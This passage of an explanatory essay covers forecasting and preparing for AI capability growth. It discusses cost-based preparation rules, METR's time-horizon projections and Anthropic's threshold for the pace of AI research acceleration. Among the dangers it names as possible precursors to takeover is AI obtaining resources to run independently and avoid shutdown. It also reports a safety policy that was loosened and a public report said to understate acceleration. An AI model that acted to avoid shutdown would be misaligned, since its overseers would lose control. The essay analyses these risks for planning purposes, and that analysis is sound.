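A planner who acts on the median forecast prepares only if the capability is more likely than not to arrive in time, however large the loss from a mistake would be. In the hospital example the chance is 46%, so the group would not prepare, even though its expected loss from not preparing is 4.6 units and preparing costs 1 unit.

The group could instead prepare for a cautious percentile, such as the fastest tenth of outcomes. This gives the right answer when the percentile matches the ratio of costs, as it does in this example. But using the same percentile for every threat wastes money on minor ones. If an attack would cost only 2 units, the group should prepare only if the chance exceeds 50%. Forecasters also tend to calculate percentiles from the past trend alone, which leaves out the possibility that the trend breaks.

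The group could instead agree in advance to order the equipment once a model's horizon passes a trigger, such as 108 hours. People who expect the trend to stop can accept this because they don't think a model will ever reach the trigger. Google has a threshold of this kind for cyberattacks. Newman and colleagues report that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed the company's early-warning level in 2025.

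However, choosing the trigger also requires a forecast. The 108-hour trigger is based on a four-month doubling time. If the horizon doubled every three months instead, it would reach 512 hours less than seven months after the trigger, more than two months before the equipment was ready.

A trigger also fails if nobody can measure whether it has been met. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier suite take 16 hours or longer. That suite therefore could not have shown reliably whether a model had passed 108 hours.

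Companies can also change a trigger before it takes effect. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, its policy included capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

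### How METR looked ahead

METR has used a cautious percentile in safety assessments of OpenAI's models. It considers two dangers that could precede an AI takeover: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can obtain the resources to run independently and avoid shutdown. Both could arise inside a company before it releases a model, so METR has to assess models that don't exist yet.

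METR first did this for GPT-5 and concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create either danger. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR calls the evaluation a big step forward in assessing near-future models, but expects that extending the approach will take considerable work as models improve.

In November 2025, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and forecast the time horizon of OpenAI's models six months ahead. The model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR resampled its data many times and, from each sample, estimated the model's horizon and how fast OpenAI's models were improving. It then projected each estimate forward from 60 days earlier, in case OpenAI had already had a similarly capable model for two months. At a four-month doubling time, this adjustment lengthens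 the predicted horizon by about 40%.

For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of these projections. The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the model's measured horizon. METR believed that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for a model to pose either danger. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would grow from 13 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours in about ten weeks.

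METR argued for treating 20 hours as safe partly because it had seen agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks make catastrophic errors outside tests, when they stocked a vending machine or organised a simple party. It also reasoned that, at least in some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, so researchers couldn't become ten times as fast without leaving much of the work unchecked.

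Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview soon exceeded METR's projection, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This shows that a limit calculated for one developer may not hold for the industry, though it doesn't prove the projection wrong, since that covered only OpenAI's models. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) had already announced plans to assess the whole industry, using extrapolation alongside tests, real-world effects and information from companies.

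The overall chance of exceeding the 97.5th-percentile projection may have been higher than 2.5%, because METR assumed that no major breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power would break the trend. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not independently verified. If there was a 10% chance of such a break, and half of all breaks would push the horizon past the projection, the overall chance would be 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 7%.

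### Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic has a threshold for how fast capability is improving, as well as thresholds for what its models can do. According to Rodriguez, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development by the time AI doubles the pace of progress. It therefore needs to predict when the pace will double.

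Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how difficult it is to decide while the trend is in doubt. The report reveals an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

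METR reviewed both versions and published its conclusions on 5 November. It agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. Brinsa explains that METR suggested "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

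These conclusions are compatible, because an early-warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it while the danger is still low. But by the time METR's review appeared, the July models were almost four months old. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says that even the one-month delay before Anthropic's own report was long at the current speed of development. At the pace METR later measured, Anthropic's index would have risen by about nine points between 15 July and METR's review.

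The pace of progress is harder to measure than the level of capability because it requires scores from at least two models, some time apart. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 15 points a year, and the pace suddenly jumps to 33. Two scores taken six months apart, each with a typical error of two points, give a 95% interval for the new pace of roughly 22 to 44 points a year. After a full year, the interval is about 27 to 39. Both intervals extend below 30, which is double the old pace, so neither confirms that the pace has at least doubled. More models would narrow the interval, but they also take time to train.

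Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration have risen as newer models became available. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR published its figure of 1.9. METR's estimates also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks varies, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Even a precise figure wouldn't settle whether Anthropic had reached its threshold, because the threshold also requires that AI be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

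Anthropic's policy partly allows for these delays. Cotra notes that the threshold applies when the company observes or expects a doubled pace, so a credible forecast is enough to trigger it. The difficulty is deciding how likely a doubling must be to count as expected. The hospital group's rule, which compares the cost of acting with the loss it might prevent, could be used to set that probability.

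METR had already asked for better advance warning when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said that the report's evidence didn't establish this. METR relied partly on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators. It also criticised the company for overlooking the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully.

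### Signs to watch during the year

The planner can update the weights as evidence arrives. The table lists four signs to check between now and November 2027. The index scores are forecasts for May 2027 that start from today's high of 174.

| Sign | Stop | Slowdown | Continuation | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best public score in May 2027 | 174 | About 178 | About 182 | About 188 |
| Computing power coming into use | Training projects cancelled | Data centres late or smaller | On schedule | On schedule, with capability rising faster than compute explains |
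| Gap between internal and public models | Closes as companies release their last models | Steady or narrowing | Steady | Widening |
| Pauses | Open-ended and across the industry | Long or frequent | Short, or at one company | Few, or too short to slow the leaders |

Suppose the best public score in May is 182, and scores typically differ from the correct branch's forecast by four points. Bayes' rule, applied to the weights in the hospital example, lowers the probability of a stop from 10% to 2% and of acceleration from 20% to 8%. It raises continuation from 40% to 60% and leaves slowdown at 30%. The score is good evidence against the two extreme branches, but only weak evidence about whether progress has begun to slow.

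Cancelled data centres may give an earlier warning, but they should change next year's weights less than those for the year after.

Public scores can mislead forecasters if the gap between internal and public models changes. thezvi points out that Anthropic's record, judged by public models alone, could look like a single jump at Mythos with little change in pace afterwards. A forecaster who saw no new releases might infer a slowdown while the company's researchers were using much better models. The date when most employees get access to a model is therefore more informative than its release date, but outsiders learn it only if the company or an evaluator publishes it.

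A company's pause can be evidence for more than one scenario. It slows progress while it lasts, but the company may have paused because its models improved faster than its safeguards. The planner should ask why the company paused before shifting all the probability to the trend stopping.

### False alarms

The cost rule produces many false alarms, so critics can object that preparing for every branch is expensive and that people stop listening after several warnings come to nothing. At a probability of exactly 10%, nine out of ten preparations prove unnecessary. Preparing still breaks even on average, because ten preparations at 1 unit each prevent one loss of 10 units.

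That calculation assumes that people respond to every warning equally well. Suppose each false alarm makes the next preparation a fifth less effective, because staff ignore instructions or managers delay spending. The chance needed to justify preparing rises from 10% to 12.5% after one false alarm and to about 16% after two. By then, the person who estimated 14% should no longer prepare. A planner should therefore consider the possible loss of trust when deciding whether to issue a warning.

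Preparing in stages reduces both costs. The hospital group could design the new system and negotiate with suppliers now, for perhaps 0.2 units, and postpone the purchase. If this cut the remaining lead time from nine months to four, the group could wait to buy until the horizon reached 256 hours instead of 108, assuming it doubles every four months. If progress stopped before then, the group would have lost only the 0.2 units.

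When preparations for several threats share a budget, the group can rank them by the expected loss each prevents per dollar. Better network monitoring might rank highly because it also helps against ordinary criminals, so the money isn't wasted if AI stops improving.

It is often hard to tell whether a warning was false. Since July 2025, OpenAI's precautions for ChatGPT Agent have included extra scrutiny of every request about biology. If nobody uses the model to make a weapon, the safeguards may have worked or the danger may never have existed. It is fairer to judge people who issue warnings on many forecasts, by recording the probability they give each time and checking whether events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten.
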